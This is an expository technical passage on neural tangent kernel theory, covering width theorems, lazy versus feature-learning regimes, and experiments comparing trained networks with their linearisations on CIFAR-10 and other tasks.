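For wide networks at random initialisation, the constants can be controlled in advance. Lee and colleagues consider a fully connected network with n units in every hidden layer, trained on squared loss by full-batch gradient descent. If the learning rate is below their limit for the infinite-width kernel, 2/(λ_min + λ_max), the output gap is at most a constant divided by √n throughout training, for any input of length at most 1. This holds with probability as close to 1 as desired when n is large enough. The same bound applies to the change in the kernel. To make the guaranteed gap ten times smaller, the network must therefore be a hundred times wider.

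The proof is a loop:

1. While the kernel stays close to its initial value, the training error shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at each step.
2. The steps shrink with the error, so the total distance the weights travel is bounded.
3. In a wide network, the Jacobian barely changes over that distance, so the kernel does stay close to its initial value.

A standard inequality for differential equations then turns the small change in the kernel into a small output gap.

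The theorem requires that the training inputs all differ, that λ_min be positive, and that the activation function have a bounded derivative that changes smoothly. ReLU fails the last condition, although Lee and colleagues use it in many of their experiments. The theorem's constants depend on depth and the training set, but not on width or training time. One of the widths that the proof requires is proportional to 1/λ_min⁴, so halving this smallest eigenvalue multiplies that width by 16. Adding training examples never raises λ_min, so the guarantee tends to require wider networks for larger datasets. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the widths in theorems of this kind may be huge.

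The √n rate may also be pessimistic. When Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits, the change in the kernel fell at a rate closer to 1/n.

Researchers set up such networks in two main ways. In the standard parameterisation, the initial weights have variance proportional to 1/n, and the learning rate must shrink as 1/n to keep training stable. In the NTK parameterisation, the variance of the initial weights doesn't depend on width and the network includes a factor of 1/√n, so the learning rate doesn't have to depend on width either. Lee and colleagues prove convergence to the linearised model for both. Learning rates above their limit can take a wide network out of the lazy regime.

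### Do the weights barely move, or is the network barely curved?

In the NTK parameterisation, each weight of a network with one hidden layer of width n moves by about 1/√n, but the total distance the weights move doesn't shrink as the network widens. For example, if 10,000 weights each move by 0.01, the total Euclidean distance is 1. The error of the expansion depends on this total distance, so Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, dispute the common explanation that the width theorem holds because the weights of a wide network hardly move.

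Their explanation is that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, becomes small. In a network with one hidden layer, this happens because, as shown above, the Hessian's norm depends on the largest contribution from any one unit, while the squared length of the gradient sums over all of them. Liu and colleagues prove that in deep networks too, the Hessian's norm falls as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, while the gradient keeps its size. This holds throughout a ball of any fixed radius around the random initial weights, and for convolutional and residual networks as well as fully connected ones. The network is therefore nearly linear in its weights within that ball, regardless of the training algorithm or loss.

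Liu and colleagues also argue that width and output scaling produce different regimes. They split κ into the initial error and the ratio ‖D²h‖ / ‖Dh‖². On their account, increasing the width shrinks the ratio, whereas multiplying the output by α shrinks the error, because this scaling is equivalent to dividing the targets by α.

Part of this disagreement comes from differing conventions. The factor 1/α can go in either part of κ, depending on whether we describe a scaled network with the original targets or the original network with scaled targets. The distance travelled also depends on the parameterisation. Liu and colleagues show in an appendix that under the standard parameterisation the total distance does shrink, as 1/√n, while the Hessian grows as √n. The ratio ‖D²h‖ / ‖Dh‖² falls as 1/√n under both parameterisations, which makes it a better guide than either distance or curvature alone.

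The Hessian account is most useful for identifying wide networks that are not close to linear. Liu and colleagues give two examples.

- **A nonlinear output.** Applying a nonlinear function φ to the output multiplies the kernel's diagonal entries by φ′(f)², which changes as f moves towards its target. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues measured the kernel of a network's raw scores and the kernel of its softmax probabilities during the same training run. At widths up to a million, the first became nearly constant and the second still changed substantially. The weights were identical, so the difference cannot come from how far they moved.
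- **A bottleneck.** One narrow hidden layer keeps the Hessian from vanishing, however wide the other layers are. With the other layers at width 10,000, Liu and colleagues varied the narrow layer from 3 to 1,000 units, and the change in the kernel fell roughly as one over the square root of that layer's width.

For a classifier, it therefore makes sense to linearise the scores and treat the softmax as part of the loss. Liu and colleagues also prove that a wide network with a suitable nonlinear output still converges to zero training loss exponentially fast. So gradient descent can converge even when the network is not close to linear, though near-linearity makes convergence easy to prove.

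### Wide networks that are not lazy

Increasing the width makes training lazy only under some scalings. Suppose a two-layer network has to change its output by 1, and its n hidden units contribute equally to that change. If the network multiplies the sum of the units' contributions by 1/√n, each contribution needs to change by only 1/√n, which vanishes as n grows. If it multiplies the sum by 1/n, which is called the mean-field scaling, each contribution has to change by about 1, so the units must change substantially at any width. Under the mean-field scaling, the learning rate grows in proportion to n to make up for the smaller gradients.

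Chizat and colleagues compared the 1/√n and 1/n scalings on the teacher–student task in 100 dimensions. As they added hidden units, the 1/√n network became lazy and had a high test loss, while the 1/n network's test loss stayed relatively close to zero.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, study deep networks in which each layer's multiplier, each layer's initial weight size and the overall learning rate vary as powers of the width. Some choices make training diverge, and others leave the network's function unchanged. For every remaining choice, they prove that the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both.

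| Scaling | Learning rate as width n grows | Infinite-width limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | proportional to 1/n | Fixed kernel |
| NTK | constant | Fixed kernel |
| Mean-field (one hidden layer) | proportional to n | Feature learning |
| Maximal update | constant | Feature learning |

Yang and Hu proposed the maximal update parameterisation, which is equivalent to the mean-field scaling when there is one hidden layer. Compared with the standard parameterisation, it makes the initial output weights smaller by a further factor of √n, which lets the hidden layers use a learning rate that doesn't shrink with width. Every feature-learning limit in this family starts with an output of exactly zero, so a zero initial output is not enough to make training lazy. It helps only when the network's scale is also large.

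The difference matters for pretraining. Yang and Hu computed both kinds of limit for Word2Vec, an early method that represents words as lists of numbers. In the fixed-kernel limit, the representations of American cities and states were essentially random even after training, whereas in the feature-learning limit, cities and states separated into groups. These results apply when the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows. They do not rule out feature learning in ordinary finite networks in the standard parameterisation, many of which do learn features.

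In two-layer networks, the scale is large enough if αn grows without limit, because the bound on κ then goes to zero. Li, Luo and Zhou (2024), in *Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint*, prove a similar result for deep, fully connected networks with smooth activations. Training is lazy if a measure of the initial output scale grows as any positive power of the width. The power is ½ for the NTK scaling and zero for the mean-field scaling, so the mean-field scaling lies on the boundary.

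When mean-field scaling is extended to deeper networks, training can stall at the start. If every layer after the first averages over its inputs, the random contributions cancel and the signal vanishes as the network widens. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) shows that with suitable learning rates such a network does train, and learns features in every layer after the first gradient step. Width alone therefore does not determine the regime of an infinitely wide network. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, attribute this regime to the relationship between the network's width, initialisation scale and learning rate.

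What "lazy" means also depends on the optimiser. Many practitioners use adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient according to the size of its recent gradients. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends Yang and Hu's classification to these methods and again finds two kinds of limit. The limit without feature learning is a nonlinear "operator regime", in which the change in the outputs is no longer a fixed kernel times the error. The closed-form solutions for gradient descent therefore don't carry over to Adam, even for an infinitely wide network that learns no features.

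## How well does linearisation at initialisation predict real networks?

Wide networks trained slowly on small datasets closely follow their linearised versions. Image classifiers trained in the usual way often don't, and can be about 30 percentage points more accurate than their linearised versions. Part of that gap arises because gradient descent often can't fit the linearised model to its training data in a reasonable time, so a linearised network's low score doesn't always show what its fixed features could achieve.

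### Experiments in which the two trainings agree

Lee and colleagues tested their width theorem by comparing networks with their linearised versions throughout training.

| Network | Width | Training images | Loss | Learning rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | 2,048 | 256, from two CIFAR-10 classes | Squared | 0.01 | Full batch |
| Convolutional, 3 hidden layers | 512 | 128, from two CIFAR-10 classes | Squared | 0.1 | Full batch, momentum |
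| Fully connected, 2 hidden layers | 2,048 | 50,000 handwritten digits | Cross-entropy | 1.0 | Batches of 64, momentum |
| Wide residual network | 1,024 | 50,000, all of CIFAR-10's training set | Squared | 1.0 | Batches of 8, momentum |

In all four cases, the two models' losses and their outputs on individual images followed similar curves. Lee and colleagues also plotted the final gap between the outputs for networks of many sizes. The gap was smaller for wider networks and larger for bigger training sets. They tested the effect of training set size on fully connected networks, using 32 to 4,096 examples.

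The learning rates apply to the NTK parameterisation, so they are lower than they look. The rate of 1.0 for the digit classifier corresponds to about 0.0005 in the standard parameterisation. Lee and colleagues chose rates low enough for training to approximate gradient flow.

Agreement between a network and its linearisation is more fragile under cross-entropy loss because the scores have no finite limit. If the two models have already drifted apart when the scores start to grow steadily, the gap becomes much larger. The scores diverged later in wider networks.

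Lee and colleagues also found that a finite network's own initial kernel predicted its training better than the infinite-width kernel did. As the width n grows, the kernel's change during training shrinks roughly as 1/n, but the gap between the initial kernel and the infinite-width kernel shrinks only as 1/√n. At a width of 2,048, ignoring constants, the gap is about 45 times as large as the change. The infinite-width formula can therefore fail even when the network's own linearisation describes it well.

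### Early training can be simpler still

*The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that a model even simpler than a linearised network can approximate a two-layer network early in training. This model is linear in the inputs, so it is essentially a weighted sum of the pixels, though for some activation functions, including ReLU, it also needs a term that depends on the input's norm.

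Their theorem covers networks that start with zero output and train on squared loss. The inputs have d dimensions and must be random vectors that a linear transformation can turn into independent entries without heavy tails. When only the first layer trains, the numbers of training examples and hidden units must both be at least about d^(1+δ), for some small positive δ. The network and the linear model then make nearly the same predictions for about

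(d log d) / η

steps, up to a constant, and their average squared difference shrinks as d grows. If the inputs vary by a similar amount in every direction, this is long enough for the linear model to get close to its best fit.

This happens because random vectors in many dimensions have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular, so the inner product x·x' of two different inputs is small compared with their squared lengths. The network's initial kernel depends on these lengths and on x·x'. Near x·x' = 0, the kernel is approximately a constant plus a multiple of x·x', which is the kernel of a linear model. Hu and colleagues prove that the error in this approximation is small for the kernel matrix as a whole, and that the approximation still holds as the kernel changes during the early phase of training.

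One experiment used a network with 256 hidden units and 20,000 training examples with random 50-dimensional inputs. The losses of the network and its linearisation at initialisation were indistinguishable for about 1,000 steps. The linear model then stopped improving, while the network continued to learn.

Hu and colleagues saw the same thing with photographs, which don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one, each with four hidden layers, to distinguish cats from horses in CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. Both networks tracked the linear model for about 1,000 steps, then began to reduce the part of the error that no linear function of the pixels could remove.

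The theorem holds even when the hidden layer has far fewer units than there are training examples, and the network can leave the lazy regime later in training. Close agreement between the network and its linearisation in the first thousand steps is therefore weak evidence that the whole of training is lazy.

### Making an image classifier lazy

Chizat and colleagues tested whether lazy training could explain the accuracy of convolutional networks. They subtracted the initial output of VGG-11, a standard image classifier, from its current output and multiplied the result by α. They then trained this scaled model on CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs with squared loss divided by α². Across eight runs, they raised α from 1, which is ordinary training, to 10 million. Accuracy dropped substantially as α grew, then levelled off, as expected if the network was approaching its linearised version.

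To check how close it had come, they measured the stability of activations. They recorded whether each ReLU unit was on or off for each test image, before and after training. A layer's stability is the share of these unit–image pairs whose state was the same both times, and the reported figure is the average over all ReLU layers. If on and off were equally common and the final states were independent of the initial ones, the stability would be about 50%.

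A stability near 100% is strong evidence of laziness, because a ReLU network's Jacobian changes abruptly when a unit switches on or off. But it isn't proof, because the measure misses changes in the strength of units that stay on. For example, when the weights of the neuron a · max(0, v·x) move from a = 2, v = 1 to a = 3, v = 2, the neuron doesn't switch on or off for any input, so its stability is 100%. Yet its linearisation gives 5x instead of 6x for positive inputs.

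Chizat and colleagues then tried to improve the lazy networks. They gave VGG-11 eight times as many channels and ResNet-18, a residual network, seven times as many. They also switched to cross-entropy, tuned the learning rates and slightly enlarged the initial weights. With α at 10 million, the stability of activations was 100%.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
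| Wide ResNet, standard training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, standard training | 99.9% | 89.7% |

The "linearised" networks here are real networks made lazy by a large α. Chizat and colleagues didn't train the Taylor expansion itself.

Lee and colleagues, who trained a wide residual network on the same images, tested whether a wide network trained at a low learning rate follows its linearisation. Chizat and colleagues tested whether a lazy network is as accurate as one trained to perform well. Despite their apparent conflict, the two results can both hold if the settings that give the best accuracy also take the network out of the lazy regime. Chizat and colleagues say that very wide networks may well be lazy, and that their claim concerns the networks that perform well.

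### Why the lazy classifiers couldn't fit their training data

The low training accuracies are surprising because these networks have far more weights than training images, so their linearised versions should be able to fit the training set almost perfectly. The linearised versions were also about as accurate on test images as on training images, so they weren't overfitting.

Chizat and colleagues traced the failure to the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel. For VGG-11 on a sample of 500 images, with ten outputs each, the kernel has 5,000 eigenvalues. The ten largest were about ten times larger than the rest, which declined roughly in inverse proportion to their rank. At that rate of decline, the thousandth eigenvalue is about a thousandth of the largest. If the learning rate is 1/λ_max, each step of gradient descent removes 0.1% of the error along the corresponding eigenvector, and 37% of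 it remains after 1,000 steps. Images made of random pixels gave similar eigenvalues, which suggests that the problem comes from the architecture rather than the photographs.

So 56.7% and 61.7% are the accuracies that gradient descent reached in the time available, and a linearised model trained to completion might do better. Chizat and colleagues cite two methods that did better with other fixed features, by training a linear classifier on features not learned from the data. These methods reached 82.3% and 84.2% on CIFAR-10.

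Chizat and colleagues also cite a result of 77.4% from *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019). They attribute it to a linearised convolutional network with a special architecture that solves the conditioning problem. But the method of training probably matters more. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) lists this work among kernel methods for infinitely wide networks with global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image before the final layer. This pooling makes the conditioning worse by a factor equal to the number of pixels, which is 1,024 for CIFAR-10. Kernel regression solves for the end point directly, so its result doesn't depend on how quickly the slow patterns decay.

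Linearised networks can be slow to train. In a 2020 study, Lee and colleagues trained the linearised version of a finite network with pooling for 14 million steps, and its training accuracy was still only 80%, or 86% in the standard parameterisation. Its test accuracy was about 70%, compared with 77% for direct kernel regression with the infinitely wide version.

### Comparing finite, linearised and infinite networks

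The same study compared ordinary networks, their linearised versions and the infinite-width kernel on CIFAR-10, using three architectures. The fully connected network had three layers of 2,048 units. The two convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels and differed only near the end, where one flattened its activations into a single list and the other used global average pooling. All the networks trained on squared loss. The test accuracies below are for the NTK parameterisation.

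| | Fully connected | Convolutional, flattened | Convolutional, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, low learning rate | 46.2% | 60.7% | 80.6% |
| Linearised network | 48.6% | 55.9% | 68.6%, training unfinished |
| Infinite-width kernel | 58.3% | 66.8% | 77.0% |
| Average of 64 ordinary networks | 58.1% | 71.3% | 85.2% |
| Average of 64 linearised networks | 58.0% | 65.5% | not available |
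| Ordinary network with weight decay, tuned learning rate and early stopping | 55.4% | 77.5% | 82.4% |

A single linearised network did much worse than the infinite-width kernel, even though both have fixed features. Most of this difference comes from the random initial weights. Averaging the outputs of 64 linearised networks with different initial weights raised the fully connected architecture's accuracy from 48.6% to 58.0%, almost the same as the kernel's. Comparing one finite network with an infinite-width kernel therefore mixes the effects of linearisation and this randomness.

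In the non-standard parameterisation, linearisation had little effect on the accuracy of fully connected networks. A single linearised network was slightly more accurate than an ordinary one, and the averages over several networks were almost equal. In the standard parameterisation, a single linearised network was about five percentage points less accurate than an ordinary one. Convolutional networks lost accuracy when linearised in both parameterisations, and averaging didn't close the gap for the flattened architecture.

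Common training practices, such as weight decay and learning rates above the limit for linearised training, can widen the gap between a real network and its linearisation. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, whereas the corresponding penalty in kernel regression pulls them towards their initial values. Combining weight decay, a tuned learning rate and early stopping raised the flattened convolutional network's score by almost 17 points, well above its kernel's.

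Lee and colleagues suggest why this architecture gains so much. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so shifting an image shifts the layer's activations. This property, called equivariance, has no effect on the output in the infinite-width limit of the flattened network. When they shifted the test images for finite networks, the wide flattened network lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected one, while a narrower version trained with weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly. They conjecture that a network can benefit from equivariance only when it is far from the lazy regime.

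The accuracy gap also depends on image preprocessing. Tuned ZCA whitening, which reduces the correlations between pixels, raised the accuracy of the infinite-width kernel for the pooled architecture from 77.0% to 83.2%. The ordinary pooled network reached 83.8% with the same preprocessing. These accuracies nearly match, but the two models may still make different predictions.

### Task difficulty and the amount of data

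A linearised model that mispredicts a network's accuracy can still be useful if it ranks tasks correctly by difficulty. *What Can Linearized Neural Networks Actually Say About Generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) compared networks with their linearisations on a range of tasks. The linearised models could rank certain tasks by how hard they were for the networks, even where the two had very different accuracies. Which was more accurate, and by how much, depended on the architecture, the task and the amount of data.

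Comparisons at a single dataset size can also mislead. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how quickly test error falls as the training set grows. The error often follows a power law, proportional to n^(−b) for n training examples. In several realistic settings, b was larger for ordinary networks than for their initial kernels, at both finite and infinite width, so the networks' error fell faster with more data.

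A difference in exponents matters more than a fixed gap in accuracy because the ratio between the two errors grows with the amount of data. Suppose, for illustration, that the exponent b is 0.25 for the kernel and 0.5 for the network. Sixteen times as much data would halve the kernel's error but cut the network's to a quarter. A kernel that matches a network on a few thousand images could fall far behind on a million.

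### A 2025 test of the infinite-width formula

Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, questioned whether wide networks behave like kernel regression at all. They generated 1,000 data points with 15-dimensional inputs and trained on two-thirds of them. The targets were random functions generated from the infinite-width tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer. They compared kernel regression with real ReLU networks with hidden layers of 10,000 units, and repeated the experiment 50 times.

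| Method | Average test error, one hidden layer | Average test error, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| Tangent kernel | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Kernel of an untrained network | 0.063 | 0.064 |

The networks' root-mean-square errors were about three times those of the tangent kernel. Adding a layer improved the networks by 7% but made almost no difference to the kernel. Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between networks and kernel regression does not hold well in practice.

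The experiment shows that a width of 10,000 doesn't guarantee that the infinite-width formula will predict a network's error. But we can't attribute the mismatch to linearisation, because Liu and colleagues didn't compare each network with its linearised version. They used a fixed learning rate of 0.002 for 3,000 or 6,000 epochs, so some parts of the error that shrink slowly may have remained. Their kernel formula also leaves out the network's random initial output, part of which survives training. And because they generated the targets from the tangent kernel, regression with that kernel had an advantage it wouldn't have on real data.

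They also argue that the tangent kernel fails to capture training, because the kernel of an untrained network, which describes training only the output layer, predicted equally well. But two kernels can have similar errors while describing different kinds of training. In the 2020 comparison by Lee and colleagues, the two kernels' accuracies on CIFAR-10 were within about a point of each other for all three architectures.

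### In-context learning with fixed features

Language models can infer a task from examples in their input without changing their weights, an ability called in-context learning. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) shows that a simple form of this ability doesn't require learned features.

In this setting, each input contains L example pairs (x_i, y_i) and one further vector x_(L+1). Each y_i is β·x_i plus noise, where β is a hidden task vector, and the model has to predict β·x_(L+1). The training inputs use only T different task vectors, so the best strategy for the training data is to memorise them and work out which one fits the examples. A model that generalises estimates β from the examples instead, so it can also handle tasks it has never seen.

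A simple way to make that estimate is to add up the vectors y_i x_i, which on average point in the direction of β, then rescale the sum and take its inner product with x_(L+1). Each term in the result multiplies one y by two coordinates of the x vectors, so the estimate is a polynomial of degree three. The parts of the solution that depend on memorising particular tasks have degree five or higher.

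The kernels that Turnbull and Simon study learn low-degree polynomials first. With few training inputs, they predict using the average training task. After about L²d²/2 inputs, where d is the dimension of x, they learn the degree-three rule and can solve new tasks. With many more inputs, they learn the higher-degree terms and start to memorise. For L = 7 and d = 5, learning the degree-three rule takes only about 600 inputs, but the rule captures only 54% of the ideal solution. This fraction is L/(L + d + 1), so it rises to 96% for L = 96 and d = 3.

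Experiments with lazy random-feature networks showed the same sequence. In one run, the error on new tasks fell between roughly 100,000 and a million training inputs, then rose after about ten million. In another, with d = 3 and L = 96, the network generalised nearly perfectly from four carefully chosen training tasks and had not begun to memorise them after a billion inputs.

Turnbull and Simon also trained ordinary 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks. Their theory predicts that memorisation depends on how far the collection of training tasks departs from a Gaussian distribution. When they removed the first departure that the theory predicts a model will use, the transformers kept generalising throughout training. Reducing this departure without removing it delayed the start of memorisation.

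This is evidence that fixed-kernel theory can predict the order in which a transformer learns, at least for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. It doesn't show that transformers train lazily, since Turnbull and Simon used generic kernels and random-feature networks rather than a transformer's tangent kernel, and they note that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient. They leave nonlinear tasks and natural language to future work.

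## What changes when the expansion is taken later in training?

Linearised training works much better if the network first trains normally for a few epochs. In the main experiments on small photographs, its error was then at most a third of its error when starting from random initial weights. After a few dozen epochs of normal training, the linearised model was about as accurate as full training. The kernel was still changing at that point, and researchers disagree about how much the later changes matter.

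### Training first, linearising later

The main evidence comes from Fort and colleagues, who spawned children from a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They chose the learning rate for linearised training, 0.001, from a small search between 0.0001 and 0.1. For a range of spawn times, they compared the linearised child's error, at its best stopping time, with that of three other models:

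- a linearised child of the untrained network, which uses the initial kernel;
- a full child from the same spawn point, trained at the same low rate of 0.001;
- an ordinary network trained for 200 epochs.

| Spawn time | Compared with the initial kernel | Compared with the low-rate full child | Compared with the 200-epoch network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First epoch or two | Error falling steeply | Clearly worse | Much worse |
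| 3 to 4 epochs | Error at least three times lower | Gap nearly gone | Still worse |
| 30 to 90 epochs | Lower still | No clear gap | About equal |

The last two columns show that, for spawn times between about 4 and 30 epochs, the linearised child does about as well as the low-rate full child, but both do worse than the 200-epoch network. The linearised child's shortfall against the 200-epoch network in this period therefore seems to depend on the parent's larger learning rate. Fort and colleagues conclude that after the first few epochs a fixed kernel describes training well at a low learning rate but not at a high one.

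Gradient descent with learning rate η cannot settle in a quadratic valley whose curvature exceeds 2/η, so large steps can carry a network out of a valley where small steps would settle. Fort and colleagues found that the largest curvature of the loss exceeded 2/η for a period early in training.

The nonlinear advantage had a similar relationship with spawn time in a ResNet-20 trained with Adam and without batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the statistics of each batch. Second-order expansions had lower errors than linear ones, but their error depended on spawn time in much the same way.

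### Measuring a moving kernel

To find out how much the kernel changes, Fort and colleagues computed it on a fixed sample of images at different times in training. They defined the kernel distance between two settings of the weights, w and w', as

S(w, w') = 1 − Tr(K K'ᵀ) / (‖K‖ ‖K'‖)

K and K' are the two kernel matrices, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The trace is the sum of the products of matching entries. The formula is therefore 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, with each treated as one long list of numbers. For tangent kernels, the result lies between 0 and 1.

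Doubling every entry of the kernel [[2, 1], [1, 2]] gives a kernel at distance 0 from the original. The identity matrix, under which correcting one example no longer affects the other, is at a distance of about 0.11 from the original.

The kernel distance ignores the kernel's overall size, so it misses some changes that affect training. For example, the kernel of the two-weight network uvx doubles during training, but the distance stays at zero. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) found that the kernel's norm also rose rapidly when real networks were trained, mostly because the whole kernel grew in scale. Most of the change came in the very first epochs.

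Kernel velocity is the kernel distance between two moments in training divided by the time between them. Fort and colleagues measured it over gaps of 0.4 epochs. It fell steeply over the first few epochs, then settled at a low but nonzero value. Their standard training schedules lowered the learning rate at set epochs, which could have slowed the kernel's change, so they repeated the experiment at a constant learning rate. The kernel again changed rapidly at first and then at a slow, steady speed.

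The error barrier between pairs of children disappeared over the same few epochs, and so did the nonlinear advantage over the linearised child at the low learning rate. Fort and colleagues describe this as a single transition from a chaotic phase of training to a stable one. The correlation doesn't establish that settling into one region of low error makes the dynamics linear, because any two quantities that shrink early in training will be correlated across spawn times.

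### Why late agreement is a weak test

A linearised child starts with its parent's outputs, so if the parent classifies 90% of the test images correctly, the child does too before any training of its own. Its stopping time is then chosen for the best result on the test set, so it is unlikely to score much worse than that. If a child spawned at 90 epochs agrees with the 200-epoch network, the agreement therefore reflects both what the parent had already learned and what the fixed kernel added.

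Suppose the parent's error is 14%, its linearised child's is 10% and the finished network's is 9%. The child has achieved four of the five percentage points of improvement that remained. This fraction is more informative about the fixed kernel than the final gap of one point, because the gap would be the same if the parent's error had already been 10% and linearised training had achieved nothing.

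Mohamadi and colleagues ran kernel regression with the pseudo-NTK on all of CIFAR-10, using weights from epochs 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200, and compared its predictions with those of the network that supplied the weights. Using trained weights improved the regression's test accuracy. For fully connected networks and some versions of ResNet-18, the results changed little after epoch 50. For convolutional networks and WideResNets, they kept changing until epoch 150, by which time the training error had vanished. Mohamadi and colleagues contrast their result with that of Fort and colleagues, noting that the earlier kernels were computed on only 500 images, but Fort and colleagues had also seen the kernel keep changing.

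A stricter test is to put the linearised child's trained weights back into the real network. Fort and colleagues' 16-layer WideResNet failed this test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Spawning the child later in training improved the linearised model but not the real network with the same weights.

The linearised child had evidently moved beyond the region where its expansion describes the network. Its lower error shows that the parent's tangent features are useful for classification, but they can be useful even when the network's own training isn't lazy. The test doesn't show that full training also leaves this region, because linearised training sometimes has to move further than full training, as in the uvx example. Fort and colleagues suggest that a linear approximation may not capture the shape of a WideResNet's low-loss regions as easily.

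### The cone effect

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, examined more closely how the kernel moves after the first few epochs. They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and measured the distance between kernels at two points in training, using gaps of several lengths. The distances were large for about the first 2,000 iterations, then fell to a low level with the same upper limit for every gap length tested.

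A common upper limit on the kernel distance across gaps of different lengths suggests that the kernel is moving around within a bounded region. If it were heading steadily in one direction, doubling a short gap should make the distance about four times as large, because 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2 for a small angle θ. Even an unconfined random walk should give larger distances over longer gaps.

Zhou and colleagues chose reference points at iterations 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 and measured how far the kernel moved from each. The distance rose at first and then stayed nearly constant. They call this the cone effect because the later kernels form a narrow cone when plotted with the initial one.

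Zhou and colleagues then tested whether this confined motion matters for accuracy. They trained each network normally up to iteration t, then switched to linearised training until iteration 10,000. Test accuracy generally rose as they moved the switch later, especially beyond iteration 2,000. If training after iteration 2,000 were fully lazy, both methods would follow the same path and the time of the switch would make no difference. They conclude that the kernel's later motion brings a substantial benefit.

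The size of the benefit is harder to interpret. With the total fixed at 10,000 iterations, a later switch leaves fewer steps for linearised training, which can be slow to fit some error patterns. Fort and colleagues also used a lower learning rate in the linearised phase, so part of the benefit may come from training longer at the higher rate.

### Where the two studies disagree

Zhou and colleagues read the earlier work as treating the kernel as approximately fixed in the second phase. But Fort and colleagues reported that the kernel kept moving at a steady speed and that its performance kept improving. A kernel can move at a steady speed and still stay within a narrow region, like someone pacing a room.

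Their accuracy results also conflict less than they first appear to. Fort and colleagues found almost no nonlinear advantage after the first few epochs when the full child trained at a learning rate of 0.001. Zhou and colleagues measured how much it helped to continue standard training for longer before linearising. When Fort and colleagues made a similar comparison, using the 200-epoch network, they too found that linearising later helped, up to a spawn time of 30 to 90 epochs. Zhou and colleagues' 10,000 iterations would be about 26 epochs with batches of 128 images, a common choice for CIFAR-10. Their experiment would then have ended before the earliest spawn time at which Fort and colleagues found accuracy nearly equal to the 200-epoch network's.

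There is still disagreement about whether to call the second phase lazy. At a low learning rate, full and linearised children of the same parent reach similar accuracy, which is consistent with laziness but doesn't prove it. At ordinary learning rates, the gains from switching to linearised training later show that the second phase is not lazy from its start. Neither study checks whether a full and a linearised child from the same late spawn point make the same predictions on individual images.

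### Are there really two phases?

Zhou and colleagues saw no clear two-phase pattern when they trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the MNIST handwritten digits. The kernel kept changing throughout training.

Even on CIFAR-like images, whether training appears to have two phases may depend on how the results are plotted. Vyas and colleagues extracted the kernel of a convolutional network at many points in training and fitted each kernel to the whole training set of 64,000 images. The task was to distinguish dogs from horses in synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. They plotted the kernel's test error against training time on log-log axes.

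For about the first 140 batches, or half an epoch, the kernel's performance hardly changed, and the real network behaved much like its linearisation at initialisation. After that, the kernel's error fell along an approximately straight line, with no slower phase, until measurements ended at 32 epochs, when the network's training error fell below 5%.

A straight line on these log-log axes means that each doubling of training time cuts the error by the same fraction. Suppose the error is 40% after one epoch and halves whenever the training time quadruples. It falls to 20% at epoch 4, 10% at epoch 16 and 5% at epoch 64. On ordinary axes this looks like a burst of learning followed by a plateau, although the same rule holds throughout. Vyas and colleagues say this is why their results are compatible with those of Fort and colleagues.

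Their test is also stricter in one respect, because their model omits the parent's output, so predictions that the parent could already make don't count towards a late kernel's accuracy. They also measured how quickly test error fell as they fitted kernels from epochs 0, 10 and 32 to more data. It fell more slowly for all three kernels than for the ordinary network. A spawn time that works well for a small dataset may therefore be too early for a larger one.

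Other studies report kernels that stabilise more completely. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked a vision transformer for 800 epochs and found that its kernel changed sharply in the first 50 and looked almost identical from epoch 219 onwards. But this kernel covered only ten training inputs, so it may still have been changing on the rest of the data.

Physicists have tested late kernels on a different problem, inferring the proton's internal structure from collision data. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025) trained small networks by plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, with a learning rate of 0.00001. These conditions are much closer to the theory's assumptions than those used to train a typical image classifier. The kernel changed quickly at first, then slowly.

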